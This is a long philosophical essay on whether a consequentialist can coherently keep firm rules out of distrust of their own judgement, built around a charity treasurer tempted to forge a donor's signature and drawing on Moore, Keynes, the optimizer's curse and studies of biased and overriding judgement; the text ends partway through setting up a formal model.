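# Refusing acts on principle as a consequentialist: firm rules and distrust of one's own judgement

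## The question and the ideas it rests on

Consequentialism is the family of ethical views on which right and wrong depend, directly or indirectly, on how good outcomes are. The best-known is utilitarianism, which counts only well-being and counts everyone's equally. Chappell (2022), in *Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism*, calls it "clearly daft" to do whatever a crude count of the obvious consequences favours, and denies that any sound utilitarian advocates this, though critics sometimes picture utilitarians as willing to do anything disreputable on that basis. Many consequentialists go further and hold that people should refuse certain acts even when a careful calculation favours them, because such calculations are so often wrong. It is not obvious that someone who thinks outcomes settle what is right can consistently hold this.

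Suppose the treasurer of a relief charity manages a large gift that the donor has restricted to building schools. Cholera breaks out in a district where the charity works, the unrestricted money has run out, and the donor cannot be reached for some weeks. A release form with the donor's signature would let her spend the gift on medicine. She could copy the signature from old letters, and nobody checks her paperwork. After weighing the likely consequences, including the chance of discovery, she concludes that forging the signature would save lives. She still refuses, although she agrees that only the outcome matters in the end. Her reason is that people who reach this sort of conclusion in this sort of position are usually mistaken, and she has no good ground for thinking she is an exception.

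### Acts, rules and expected value

Consequentialists disagree about what should be judged by its outcomes. On act-consequentialism, an act is right when no available alternative has a better outcome, so the treasurer's forgery must be compared with whatever else the treasurer could do that day. On rule-consequentialism, an act is right when it fits the rules whose general acceptance would have the best outcome, so we must ask what would happen if people generally accepted a rule letting treasurers forge signatures in emergencies. An act-consequentialist can still care a good deal about rules. Eggleston (2014) explains in *Act utilitarianism* that rules can be useful for restraining and coordinating people, and that their existence changes what an act will lead to, but that complying with a rule does not in itself affect whether an act is right.

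A "better outcome" can mean one that is actually better or one that could reasonably have been expected to be better. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes in a freak accident and kills the passenger. Alice acted wrongly, though blamelessly, if rightness depends on actual outcomes, but she acted rightly if it depends on the outcomes she could reasonably have expected. The usual way to make the second standard precise is to use expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, gives the example of an act with a 40 per cent chance of an outcome worth +5 and a 60 per cent chance of one worth −3. Its expected value is 2 − 1.8, or 0.2, so the act is just worth doing if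 the alternative has a value of zero, even though it is more likely than not to do harm.

The treasurer's sum has the same form. Suppose that an undiscovered forgery would save 40 lives, that a discovered one would cost 300 on balance because donors would desert the charity, and that she puts the chance of discovery at 5 per cent. Counting in lives, the expected value of forging is

0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 300 = 38 − 15 = +23.

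That is a clear case for forging. But if the chance of discovery is really 20 per cent, the figure becomes 32 − 60, or −28. The figure falls to zero at a little under 12 per cent, and few people can tell a 5 per cent risk from a 12 per cent one just by thinking about it.

Whether +23 is the forgery's expected value or only the treasurer's estimate of it depends on where the probabilities come from. Hooker lists three possible sources: what the agent believes, what people around the agent believe, and what the available evidence supports. If the probabilities come from the treasurer's own beliefs, she can be wrong about little except her arithmetic. If they come from the evidence, her 5 per cent can be mistaken, and her calculation can favour an act whose expected value is negative. Anyone who distrusts their own calculations, and doesn't just fear bad luck, needs something like the evidence-based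 reading.

### What makes an act right, and how to decide

Bergström (1996), in *Reflections on Consequentialism*, uses a lottery to show an odd result of actual-outcome consequentialism. Ten thousand tickets remain unsold, buyers may ask for any number, and number 4711 will win a million dollars. Bergström could buy that ticket and give the prize to Oxfam. If actual outcomes determine what is right, going to the cinema instead is wrong, even though nobody could have known the winning number. Bergström concludes that a moral standard is no good if nobody can act on it. The usual reply is that this misunderstands what a moral standard is for.

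The reply depends on separating a standard of rightness from a decision procedure. A standard of rightness is what makes acts right or wrong, whether or not anyone can apply it when deciding. A decision procedure is the method a person uses to decide. Investing, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses, shows the difference. An investment is judged by its total return. An investor may do better to put her money in an index fund, which holds a slice of the whole market, and ignore her hunches about particular companies than to estimate the return on every share and buy the highest. Total return is still the standard for judging her investments, even though she doesn't choose shares by estimating it.

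The distinction between a method of deciding and an account of what makes acts right is at least as old as the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, but it is usually credited to Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*. Critics had been arguing that act-utilitarianism defeats itself in practice. Someone who stops to compare the benefits of saving a drowning man with those of leaving him will finish too late to save him. Calculating is also an act, so a consistent utilitarian would first have to calculate whether to calculate, and so on without end. Bales replied that such arguments count against one method of deciding but not against the account of what makes acts right, because the two are logically independent. The paper's Polish version, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973), gives the example of a person in a burning building who would die in the flames if he stopped to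 work out whether the jump would be fatal. Nobody concludes from this that Newton's laws are no help in dealing with the world.

People who seldom apply a standard directly can still use it to compare decision procedures. Which procedure is best is then a question of fact, and the answer may differ from person to person. It is unclear how far this goes. Ord (2005), in *Consequentialism and decision procedures*, observes that most texts mention the reply only briefly, although it may entail that a consequentialist should give up calculation altogether.

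Consequentialists almost never defend act-by-act calculation as a general way of deciding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) lists Mill, Sidgwick, Moore and many later writers who reject it. Most of them keep the act-consequentialist standard but recommend deciding by familiar rules, such as not stealing, not lying and keeping promises. Philosophers often call this combination indirect consequentialism, though Eggleston notes that the term also covers rule-consequentialism. This report uses the term in the wider sense, for any consequentialism on which people should usually decide by something other than calculating the outcome of each act.

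### Three reasons for rules

Why would a person who cares about outcomes do better with rules? Hooker's answer comes down to error, cost and assurance.

People can make errors at every step of a calculation. They overlook options, fail to foresee what an option will lead to, misjudge how good or bad that would be, and guess the probabilities. They also make slips, especially in a hurry. And they are biased in their own favour, so they underestimate the size and likelihood of the harms they might do to others. The treasurer may very much want to be the person who stopped the outbreak, and a wish like that can easily lead someone to estimate a probability a few points too low.

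The time it takes to calculate would matter even to someone who never made a mistake. Hooker imagines choosing between two inexpensive bicycles for the ride to work. Months of research might reveal which is slightly better, but each working day without a bicycle means an extra forty-five minutes of walking, and that lost time soon outweighs any difference between the two.

Assurance concerns how far people can rely on one another. If everyone knew that their neighbours would break a promise or take their property whenever they had convinced themselves it was for the best, people would spend much of their effort guarding against one another and would cooperate less. D. H. Hodgson and John Harsanyi argued that trust would break down, while Peter Singer and David Lewis argued that it would not.

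In ordinary life these reasons overlap, and part of what people fear in one another is biased calculation. The treasurer's case separates them. The effort of calculating cannot explain her refusal, because she has already done the calculation. Assurance explains only a little, because other people's trust depends on what they know or suspect. Nobody will know about the forgery unless it comes out, and she has included that risk in her figures. But a calculation done in private is as likely to be wrong as any other. She refuses because of this risk of error, and the dispute that matters here is whether a consequentialist can coherently refuse on that ground.

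For this purpose the treasurer needs a firm rule, one that she keeps even when she calculates that breaking it would be better in the case at hand. In 1903, G. E. Moore defended keeping certain rules in this way. The act-utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, whom Bales quotes, treated moral rules as rules of thumb, rough guides to follow when there is no time to think or when thinking is not worth the effort. An agent sets aside a rule of thumb whenever her calculation for the case goes against it, so a rule of thumb against forgery would not stop the treasurer once she had calculated her +23.

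A firm rule need not be absolute. Hooker's list of rules, for example, includes one requiring people to prevent disasters, which overrides the rules against lying and promise-breaking when enough is at stake. A rule against forgery could include several exceptions and still be firm, provided that none of them allows forgery whenever the person calculates that it would do more good. However, a person with a firm rule will also refuse in many cases where breaking it would have the better outcome. If the treasurer's figures are right, for example, people will die because she refuses.

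### Three charges of incoherence

Critics who call this position incoherent have meant at least three different things, and answering one objection does not necessarily answer the others.

One objection is to rule-consequentialism as a theory. Suppose that "do not forge" is part of the standard of rightness itself. Then forging is wrong even in a true exception, when keeping the rule means that more people die. But the rule was justified by its good outcomes, and in this case keeping it has a worse outcome than breaking it. Judging the act by the rule therefore seems to defeat the purpose of having the rule. Smart called this attachment to rules "rule worship". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the objection assumes that rule-consequentialism contains an overriding commitment to maximise the good, in which case the theory forbids an act that its own commitment requires.

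The act-consequentialist avoids this problem by leaving rules out of the standard, but then faces the objection that she judges acts by one standard and decides by another. Suppose the treasurer judges acts by their outcomes but decides by the rule against forgery. If forgery really would have the best outcome, she ought to use the best decision procedure available to her, yet she ought not to do what it selects. Act-consequentialists also usually hold that people should blame someone only when blaming does good. It could therefore be correct to blame the treasurer for a refusal she reached by exactly the method the theory recommends, and it could also be correct to blame her for an act that was right. Hooker grants that this is not strictly inconsistent, but finds the combination "extremely counterintuitive".

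The remaining charge concerns the person at the moment of choice, so it would arise even if both kinds of theory were sound. Hooker describes an employee whose boss asks whether she left work early the day before. She did, and nobody saw her. Telling the truth will harm their relationship, and by stipulation she can work out the expected values on the spot. They favour lying, but the rule she has adopted requires her to tell the truth. Hooker uses the example to show that a standard and a procedure can give different answers, but it also shows someone who believes one act is better at the moment she is about to do the other. The treasurer is in the same position with more at stake. Bales reports an early version of the charge, made against rules of thumb, that an agent who doesn't think about the particular case can hardly justify following the rule in it, while one who does think about it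 is back to calculating.

Self-distrust, the belief on good evidence that one's own judgements of a certain kind are often wrong, was supposed to provide the justification. The critic can reply with a dilemma. If knowing how often such calculations fail has already lowered the treasurer's confidence that the forgery would save lives, she no longer judges it best to forge, and she can refuse without any rule. If it hasn't, she is standing by while people die whom she believes she could save.

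## Estimating how often one's own judgement of outcomes goes wrong

The treasurer refuses because she thinks that people who reach her sort of conclusion in her sort of position are usually mistaken. So far she has only assumed this factual claim. Whether self-distrust can justify a firm rule depends on how often such conclusions are wrong and in which direction. Errors that mostly favour forgery support a rule against it more strongly than errors that are equally likely to go either way.

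### Where the errors come from

The treasurer could have gone wrong at every step Hooker lists in the calculation. She compared only forging and refusing, but the charity's bank might have lent the money against next month's donations. She counted the donors who would leave if the forgery came out, but not the chance that a junior colleague would see her do it and later forge a signature for a worse reason. Her figure of 300 lives lost if the forgery came out is a guess about how much good the lost donations would have done, and the 5 per cent is also a guess.

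Some of these mistakes make forging look better than it is, but a slip in arithmetic is as likely to count against forging as for it. Overlooking an option can only favour forging, because it removes an alternative that might have been better. Overlooking consequences probably favours forging too. The treasurer first considered forging the signature because it might save lives, so she counted that benefit from the start but had to look for the costs. People's bias in their own favour would have the same effect, although the treasurer gains no money by forging, so her bias would have to come from her wish to be the one who stopped the outbreak.

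In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, suggests how a bias of this sort could have evolved in people who sincerely mean well. He describes revolutionaries who believe themselves morally better than the corrupt rulers they want to replace, then become corrupt once they hold power, without necessarily having planned to. Ancestors who believed they were seizing power for the good of the tribe, and then used it to their own advantage, had more children as a result, so people today may have inherited both the belief and the behaviour that follows it. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware". If he is right, my conviction that everyone would benefit if I took charge is poor evidence that they would, because I would probably have that conviction whether or not it was true.

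If a rule forbids cheating to seize power when it *seems* to benefit the tribe, someone can reply that in this case it doesn't just seem that way. Yudkowsky therefore accepts a paradoxical-sounding rule against cheating to seize power even when doing so would be a net benefit to the tribe. He also considers what a human should tell a philosopher who stipulates that killing one person will certainly save five. One answer is that no human can be that certain, so the question doesn't apply to us. Yudkowsky regards this as a dodge, but he still keeps the prohibition for himself. He would not impose it on a society of artificial intelligences that made well-calibrated estimates. He points out that creatures with the opposite bias, who overestimated the harm their own gains did to others, would need the opposite rule, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen.

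The example of the breathless creatures shows how much the argument depends on the size and direction of the bias. Yudkowsky appeals to "historical statistics" on where such reasoning has led but gives none, and the evolutionary story is a conjecture. That story also concerns only acts that bring the agent power or some other advantage, and the treasurer would gain very little of either from a forgery that nobody ever hears of.

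### The optimizer's curse

An agent with no self-serving bias would still tend to overrate the act she chooses. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Suppose an analyst estimates the values of several options, her estimates are neither too high nor too low on average, and she picks the option with the highest estimate. An option can come out on top because it is good or because she happened to overestimate it, and often for both reasons. Her estimate for the chosen option is therefore too high on average.

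The highest estimate is always at least as high as the estimate for the option that is really best, so on average it is at least as high as the best option's true value. No option is truly worth more than that, including the one the analyst picks for having the highest estimate. So on average the highest estimate is at least as high as the true value of the option picked, and it is strictly higher whenever errors could put the wrong option on top.

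The size of the effect depends on how many options there are and how far apart their true values lie. Suppose ten options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then the largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.54 on average. An analyst who picks the option with that estimate expects a gain of about one and a half and gets nothing. The average is 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three, and about 2.5 with a hundred.

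The effect shrinks when the options differ in true value, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They published a correction in 2007 after a reader found an error in their simulation of three options. If the true values lie one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73 per cent of the time, and the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average, not 0.22 as the original paper reported. If the true values lie three standard deviations apart, she picks the best option 98 per cent of the time, and the average shortfall is 0.07.

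Suppose forging the signature looked like the best of ten irregular ways the treasurer considered for finding the money. Suppose also that none of the ten would do better than refusing, and that her estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 15 lives. On average, the highest of her ten estimates would show a gain of 1.54 × 15, or about 23 lives, which is the figure she got for the forgery. The more ways around the rule she considers, the less she should trust her estimate for the one that looks best.

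The scheme with the highest estimate is still her best bet among the ten, if she knows nothing else to separate them and her estimates are equally unreliable. But its inflated estimate misleads her when she compares the scheme with an option she knows much better, such as continuing to keep the charity's accounts honestly. She has done that for years and has a fair idea of what happens when she does, whereas she has never forged anything. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate for its likely error by Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism".

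### How far a personal stake shifts an estimate

Researchers have tried to measure self-serving judgement directly in bargaining experiments. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, paired 98 business students as plaintiff and defendant in a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both students read the same 27 pages of evidence. They had half an hour to settle a claim for $100,000, and each lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes they took. If they failed to agree, the plaintiff would receive whatever a judge had awarded after reading the same material. Before bargaining, each student guessed the judge's award, and the researchers rewarded close guesses. Even so, among pairs who received no special instructions, the plaintiffs' guesses exceeded the defendants' by $21,783 on average. The judge had awarded $30,560. Thirty-five per cent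 of these pairs failed to settle.

The remaining pairs first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Their guesses differed by only $4,676, and only 4 per cent of the pairs failed to settle. Telling people about the bias had no such effect. In earlier experiments by members of the same group, students who learned about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. This is a problem for anyone who relies on self-distrust, because the treasurer could know about the bias and still believe that her 5 per cent was free of it. She would probably do better to write out the full case against forging before settling on a figure.

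Similar evidence comes from outside the lawsuit experiments. Babcock and colleagues describe a 1979 study in which people said what ten hours' work should earn if seven hours earned $25. Their average answer was $35.24 when they had done the ten hours themselves and $30.29 when somebody else had. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Babcock and Loewenstein also report a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. They attribute the bias to people evaluating information selectively, which would explain why listing the weaknesses of one's own case helps.

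The effect may be smaller than these figures suggest. In a 1995 experiment, the same researchers and Colin Camerer had found that students settled less often if they learned which side they were on before reading the evidence rather than after. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this experiment in a computer laboratory. Settlements fell again, but by much less, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured the hypothesis that there was no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner nevertheless count the replication as a success, and they found that the drop was entirely due to participants giving too much weight to their own side's legal arguments. A personal stake probably does bias people's estimates, but it would be rash to apply the $21,783 figure to any other setting.

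### Forecasters, and people who overrule a score

The treasurer's figures also depend on forecasts of how an epidemic will spread and what donors will do if they find out, perhaps years later. The best-known study of such forecasts is by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the average expert did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules that extrapolated from the past.

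Managers and officials who can overrule a statistical score are closer to the treasurer's position than Tetlock's experts, who were not deciding whether to depart from a rule. These managers and officials have a standing recommendation and some private reason to think that this case is different.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service work, in jobs similar to data entry or call handling, where the median worker left after 99 days. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could make exceptions, hiring a yellow ahead of a green or a red ahead of either, and on average they made about 22 per cent of the exceptions they could have made. Each increase of one standard deviation in a manager's rate of exceptions went with job tenures about 6 per cent shorter,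 even among managers at the same location with similar pools of applicants. The opposite would be expected if managers made exceptions only when they had noticed something that the test had missed.

Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over and then hired in a later month. Among those who had lost out to a red, greens stayed roughly 14 per cent longer than the red did, and yellows 12 per cent longer. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed only 4 per cent longer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Where the firms had measured output, there was no sign that exceptions improved it, so the managers do not seem to have been giving up loyalty for productivity. The study's main weakness is that its data cover hires and not job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down looks like one who ignored the test. Several checks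 that Hoffman and colleagues ran make this an unlikely explanation.

Bail judges make a similar choice with more at stake. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city, where a risk score came with a recommendation to release or detain each defendant until trial. The judges overruled the recommendation in 18 per cent of cases. The researchers measured the rate of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, among the defendants each judge released. They compared it with the rate expected if the judge had released the same number of people strictly in order of their scores. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the score, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better to choose their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct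 by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent.

The other 10 per cent of judges did better than the score. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and overruled the score about as often, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made better use of facts that the score left out. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. A treasurer who has just visited a cholera ward could make the same kind of error.

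Overruling a score is sometimes right. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas, imagined a formula that makes it very likely that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Nobody sensible would stick to the formula after hearing that the professor had just broken his leg. But a broken leg is an unusually good reason for an exception, because anyone can check it, it more or less settles the matter by itself, and it is too rare for the formula to have taken it into account. The managers and judges presumably thought they had good reasons too. The treasurer can ask which of her reasons a stranger would accept as readily as a broken leg. These would include the cholera outbreak but not her estimate of the chance of discovery.

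Angelova and colleagues review evidence from medicine, which is similarly mixed. One study found that most departures from the guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification, and that many doctors' decisions were no better than random. Another found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more.

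All of these studies concern routine predictions. A hiring manager makes the same kind of decision repeatedly, everyone agrees that a missed court date is a bad result, and the score is based on data from similar cases. The rule against forgery didn't come from such data, and a treasurer may face only one such choice in her career. People might go wrong more often in grave moral choices, because emotions are strong and they have had little practice. They might also go wrong less often, because most people consider forging a signature only when the reasons look unusually good, and then they think about it for longer. The treasurer therefore can't adopt the 90 per cent figure, which describes bail judges and their scores, as her own error rate. But it does make it harder for her to believe that experience and good intentions are enough to make her exceptions reliable.

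### Learning from outcomes when to keep a rule

People might learn when to rely on rules if they could see how their choices turned out. Maier, Cheung and Lieder tested this in four experiments with 2,328 participants (*Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, 2025). Each participant faced 13 dilemmas, such as whether to buy stolen financial records in order to convict tax evaders. One option followed a moral rule, and the other looked better on a simple weighing of costs and benefits. After each choice, participants read what happened. For one randomly chosen group, the cost–benefit option always turned out well and the rule option badly, and for the other group it was the reverse.

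In the first experiment, the share of people choosing the cost–benefit option rose from 52 to 68 per cent in the group for which it worked, and fell from 56 to 44 per cent in the group for which it failed. This learning carried over to some extent to decisions about real money. In the second experiment, participants divided £200 between two medical charities, one of which promoted trials that speed up vaccine development by deliberately infecting healthy volunteers. People for whom cost–benefit reasoning had worked gave that charity £97.70 on average, and the others gave it £86.73. The difference was barely statistically significant, and in the later experiments the effect on donations was clear only among people who had drawn a general lesson about the two ways of deciding.

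Participants were much more likely to learn a general lesson in favour of cost–benefit reasoning than in favour of rules. According to the researchers' model of the second experiment, 89 per cent of the group for which cost–benefit reasoning worked learned something about how to decide, compared with 28 per cent of the group for which rules worked. Most of the rules group seem to have learned only whether it was better to act or to do nothing. Maier and colleagues suggest that this is because cost–benefit reasoning applies to every dilemma, while the relevant rule changed from one dilemma to the next. Learning that telling the truth works out well, for example, taught participants nothing about killing. If the same thing happens in ordinary life, a person who had done equally well by rules and by cost–benefit reasoning could become too confident in cost–benefit reasoning.

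The researchers decided in advance which strategy would succeed, so the experiments do not show which one succeeds outside the laboratory. Maier and colleagues say they do not know, and that there is probably no general answer. They are hopeful about situations where people get frequent, prompt and accurate feedback on their decisions, but a treasurer deciding whether to forge a signature cannot expect feedback to be any of these things.

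### Estimating one's own hit and false-alarm rates

The treasurer needs two figures about her own judgement. Her hit rate is how often she judges that she should break the rule when breaking it would have the better outcome. Her false-alarm rate is how often she makes the same judgement when keeping the rule would be better. Neither is much use alone, because someone who always favours breaking the rule has a perfect hit rate and someone who never does has no false alarms.

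She could begin with small matters. Whenever one of the charity's rules, such as a spending limit or a reporting deadline, seems to prevent something better, she writes down which option she thinks is better and her figures. She does this before she knows the outcome, because people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Some months later, a colleague judges which option would have been better in each case. Suppose that after several years there are 50 entries, as follows.

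| | Judged "break the rule" | Judged "keep the rule" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True exceptions | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary cases | 9 | 36 | 45 |

Her hit rate is 4 out of 5, or 80 per cent, and her false-alarm rate is 9 out of 45, or 20 per cent. She was mistaken on 9 of the 13 occasions when she wanted to break a rule, even though her judgement seems fairly good, because ordinary cases are so much more common than true exceptions. Whether she should have kept the rules every time also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

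The same log would help her find out why her judgement goes wrong. After carrying out a plan, she can compare the result with her estimate, and a regular shortfall would suggest the optimizer's curse or plain optimism. To see how much her own wishes bias her estimates, she can ask someone with no stake in the matter to estimate the same probabilities from the same papers, much as the bargaining experiments compared two readers of the same evidence. She can do this for spending limits but hardly for the forgery, since asking a colleague how likely anyone is to notice would reveal the plan.

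Even a careful log gives only rough estimates. With four hits in only five true exceptions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the hit rate runs from 28 to 99 per cent. The false-alarm rate is based on 45 cases, and its interval still runs from about 10 to 35 per cent. In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases per judge, but their estimates for individual judges were still generally too imprecise to tell how well a particular judge had done. They could estimate only what share of the judges did well or badly.

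The colleague who reviews the log also has to judge what would have happened if the treasurer had chosen differently, and often nobody knows. The bail study faced the same problem, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date. Without a way to estimate these missing outcomes, Angelova and colleagues could have said only that between 0 and 98 per cent of the judges did worse than the score. They reached a more precise figure because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so they could use the defendants whom lenient judges released to estimate how those whom strict judges detained would have behaved. The colleague has no similar group of treasurers who faced the same epidemic. The treasurer will never learn whether anyone would have discovered the forgery if she refuses and people die, or whether the money would have turned up anyway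 if she forges the signature and the medicine arrives.

The record is shortest for the gravest choices, which most people face only a few times in their lives. Someone who had made three such judgements and been right every time could still, at the same level of confidence, have an error rate as high as 63 per cent. Other people's experience can fill some of the gap, but it is a biased sample, because we hear mostly about forgeries that were discovered and not about those that saved lives and stayed secret. The treasurer can also learn something from her log of small cases, provided that she judges as well with lives at stake as she does about reporting deadlines. If she has always kept a firm rule against forgery, she has no forgeries of her own to learn from.

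## Comparing a fixed rule with case-by-case judgement

A treasurer with no record of her own hits and false alarms could still appeal to G. E. Moore's argument that a person should never break a rule that is generally useful and generally practised, however strong the case for an exception looks (*Principia Ethica*, 1903, chapter 5, "Ethics in Relation to Conduct").

### Moore's argument

The argument has five steps.

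1. Exceptions exist. No kind of action has the best result in every case, so in some cases breaking even a well-established rule will probably be best.
2. Keeping the rule is best in a large majority of cases, so in any particular case it is probably wrong to break it.
3. We know very little about what a particular act will lead to, or how good or bad the results would be. It is therefore doubtful whether our judgement of the case can ever outweigh the general probability in step 2.
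4. When the question of breaking a rule comes up at all, we usually have a strong desire for something we would get by breaking it, and this biases our judgement.
5. So we can be sure that there are exceptions, but "we can never know which those cases are", and we should never break the rule.

If the argument works, the treasurer can refuse without checking her figures. Forging signatures usually does harm, her 5 per cent is a guess, and she badly wants to stop the outbreak.

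Moore adds a reason for keeping rules that applies even when someone sees clearly that breaking the rule is best in their case. People who hear of the breach will notice its resemblance to ordinary wrongdoing and not the circumstances that justified it, so the example will mostly encourage harmful breaches. The person who broke the rule will also find it easier to approve of a similar act when the justification is missing. Moore even thinks it is good to punish someone for a breach that was "right in his case but generally wrong", because relaxing the penalty would encourage others. But these are effects of the breach, and the treasurer could have included them in her calculation. A forgery that nobody discovers sets no example for others, though it might make her readier to forge again.

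The word "never" applies only to rules that are both useful and widely kept. Where certain kinds of theft are common practice, Moore says, it is very doubtful whether one person does any good by abstaining. He still thinks there is a strong probability in favour of following an existing custom, even a bad one, and the penalties for defying it may be decisive. But he does not claim that this probability always outweighs the individual's judgement. Someone who departs from a bad custom in favour of a better rule already knows that the better rule would do more good if everyone followed it, and any example they set helps to break down the bad custom. Moore thinks such cases are very rare. The treasurer's is not one of them, since charities generally refuse to forge donors' signatures and benefit from refusing.

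### From "usually" to "never"

Even if following a rule is usually best, it doesn't follow, without some further premise, that the treasurer should ignore evidence about her own case. On almost every day of the year it is best not to call the fire brigade, but people should still call it when they smell smoke. Unlike most people who forge signatures, the treasurer faces a cholera outbreak and has no other money to spend, so forging is more likely to be for the best in her case than in a forgery picked at random.

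The further premise is supposed to be that we can never know which cases are exceptions. If knowing means being certain, this is true but doesn't help, because the treasurer can't be certain that hers is an ordinary case either. If the premise means that people have no evidence about which cases are exceptions, it is false, because the outbreak is evidence. Moore needs the intermediate claim that people can tell exceptions from ordinary cases to some extent, but not reliably enough to justify acting on their judgement. Step 3 comes close to this, but Moore says only that it "seems doubtful" whether the individual's judgement can outweigh the general probability, which is only weak support for "never". He also doesn't work out how reliable a person would have to be.

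### Keynes's objection and Moore's book of 1912

John Maynard Keynes was a twenty-year-old mathematics student when G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* appeared. About three months later, in January 1904, he presented a reply, *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, to the Apostles, a private discussion society at Cambridge. He took the title from a chapter of Moore's book.

Moore had said earlier in that chapter that it is difficult to see how we can show that one act will even probably have a better total result than another. One difficulty is that an act's effects go on indefinitely, and we can foresee only the near ones. Keynes asks us to suppose that an act will do more good than harm over the next year, and that we know nothing about its effects after that. He argues that we then have more evidence that the act is right than that it is wrong, so it is probably right. He relied on a version of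 the principle of indifference, which says that two possibilities are equally probable if our evidence gives us no reason to choose between them. On this principle, the unknown later effects are as likely to be good as bad, so we can leave them out of the comparison.

This is a good reply to the worry about the distant future. The treasurer can't say what either forging or refusing will have led to in a hundred years, so her ignorance gives her no reason to prefer the rule. But the reply doesn't address the bias in step 4, because errors that mostly favour forgery don't cancel out. The principle of indifference applies only when we have no reason to expect errors in one direction more than the other. A strong desire for one of the results is such a reason, and so is having picked the most promising of several schemes, because of the optimizer's curse.

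According to an editorial note to Keynes's paper, Keynes took Moore to think of probability as frequency, the number of times something happens divided by the number of times it might have happened. On this reading, Moore falls back on rules because we have no such figures for the long-run effects of our acts. Keynes later developed a different theory, in which probability is a logical relation between evidence and conclusion, so that even a one-off event can have a probability. *Keynes and the Ethics of Socialism* (2019), an article hostile to Keynes's politics, holds that this theory left people free to break general rules, including the rule against stealing. I think this gives the theory too much credit. It allows the treasurer to assign a probability to the discovery of this one forgery, but it doesn't make her good at doing so. Frequencies also remain useful to her, because although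 the forgery may be a unique event, her judgement that she should break a rule is one of many such judgements, and we can count how many of them were wrong.

In a 1938 memoir, quoted in *Keynes and the Ethics of Socialism*, Keynes recalled that he and his friends had claimed the right to judge every case on its merits, and also "the wisdom, experience and self-control to do so successfully". Moore denied the second claim, but neither he nor Keynes offered any figures.

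Bateman, in *G. E. Moore and J. M. Keynes*, says that Keynes helped change Moore's mind about following general rules. On this account, Moore was a rule utilitarian in 1903 and an act utilitarian by the time of his *Ethics* (1912), where he argued that individuals are always justified in judging a case for themselves and have no obligation to follow such rules.

Moore's *Ethics* (1912) only partly supports this. Moore begins by remarking that almost everybody agrees that certain kinds of action ought, as a general rule, to be avoided. In his chapter on results as the test of right and wrong, he argues that hardly any ordinary moral rule has the best results in every case. He also denies that we could have a duty to keep a rule whatever the consequences, because he finds it self-evident that knowingly making the world worse is wrong. But the treasurer can accept all of this, since she doesn't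 know that refusing will make the world worse. In this chapter Moore drops his earlier advice never to break a useful rule, but he doesn't give people a general permission to judge for themselves.

The label "rule utilitarian" doesn't fit Moore's 1903 book well. Moore said there that a person's breach of a rule can be "right in his case", so his standard of rightness was already the outcome of the act. The rule he later dropped was advice about how to decide.

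Moore's *Ethics* (1912) instead offers a principle about blame. Whether an act is right depends on its actual results, but a person who passes over the course they have every reason to think best deserves the strongest blame, even if their choice turns out well. C. D. Broad, in *The Doctrine of Consequences in Ethics* (1914), compared this theory with Bertrand Russell's, which ties rightness to probable results, and observed that both have to bring in probability somewhere. The treasurer has to consider probability when she asks which course she has every reason to think best. If her reasons include how often people in her position are mistaken, that course may be to refuse. The book therefore does not settle the dispute about rules. Thirty years later, in a remark quoted in the introduction to the 2005 edition, Moore said that he preferred it to *Principia Ethica* as "far less full of confusions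 and invalid arguments". It is unclear whether he had the argument about rules in mind.

### How reliable a judge has to be

Suppose the treasurer faces a long series of decisions in which she could break some rule. One policy is to keep the rule every time, and the other is to break it whenever she judges that she should. Let *p* be the share of decisions that are true exceptions, and 1 − *p* the share that are ordinary cases. Let *g* be the gain from breaking the rule in a true exception and *L* the loss from breaking it in an ordinary case, both relative to keeping it. Let *h* be her hit rate and *f* her false-alarm rate.

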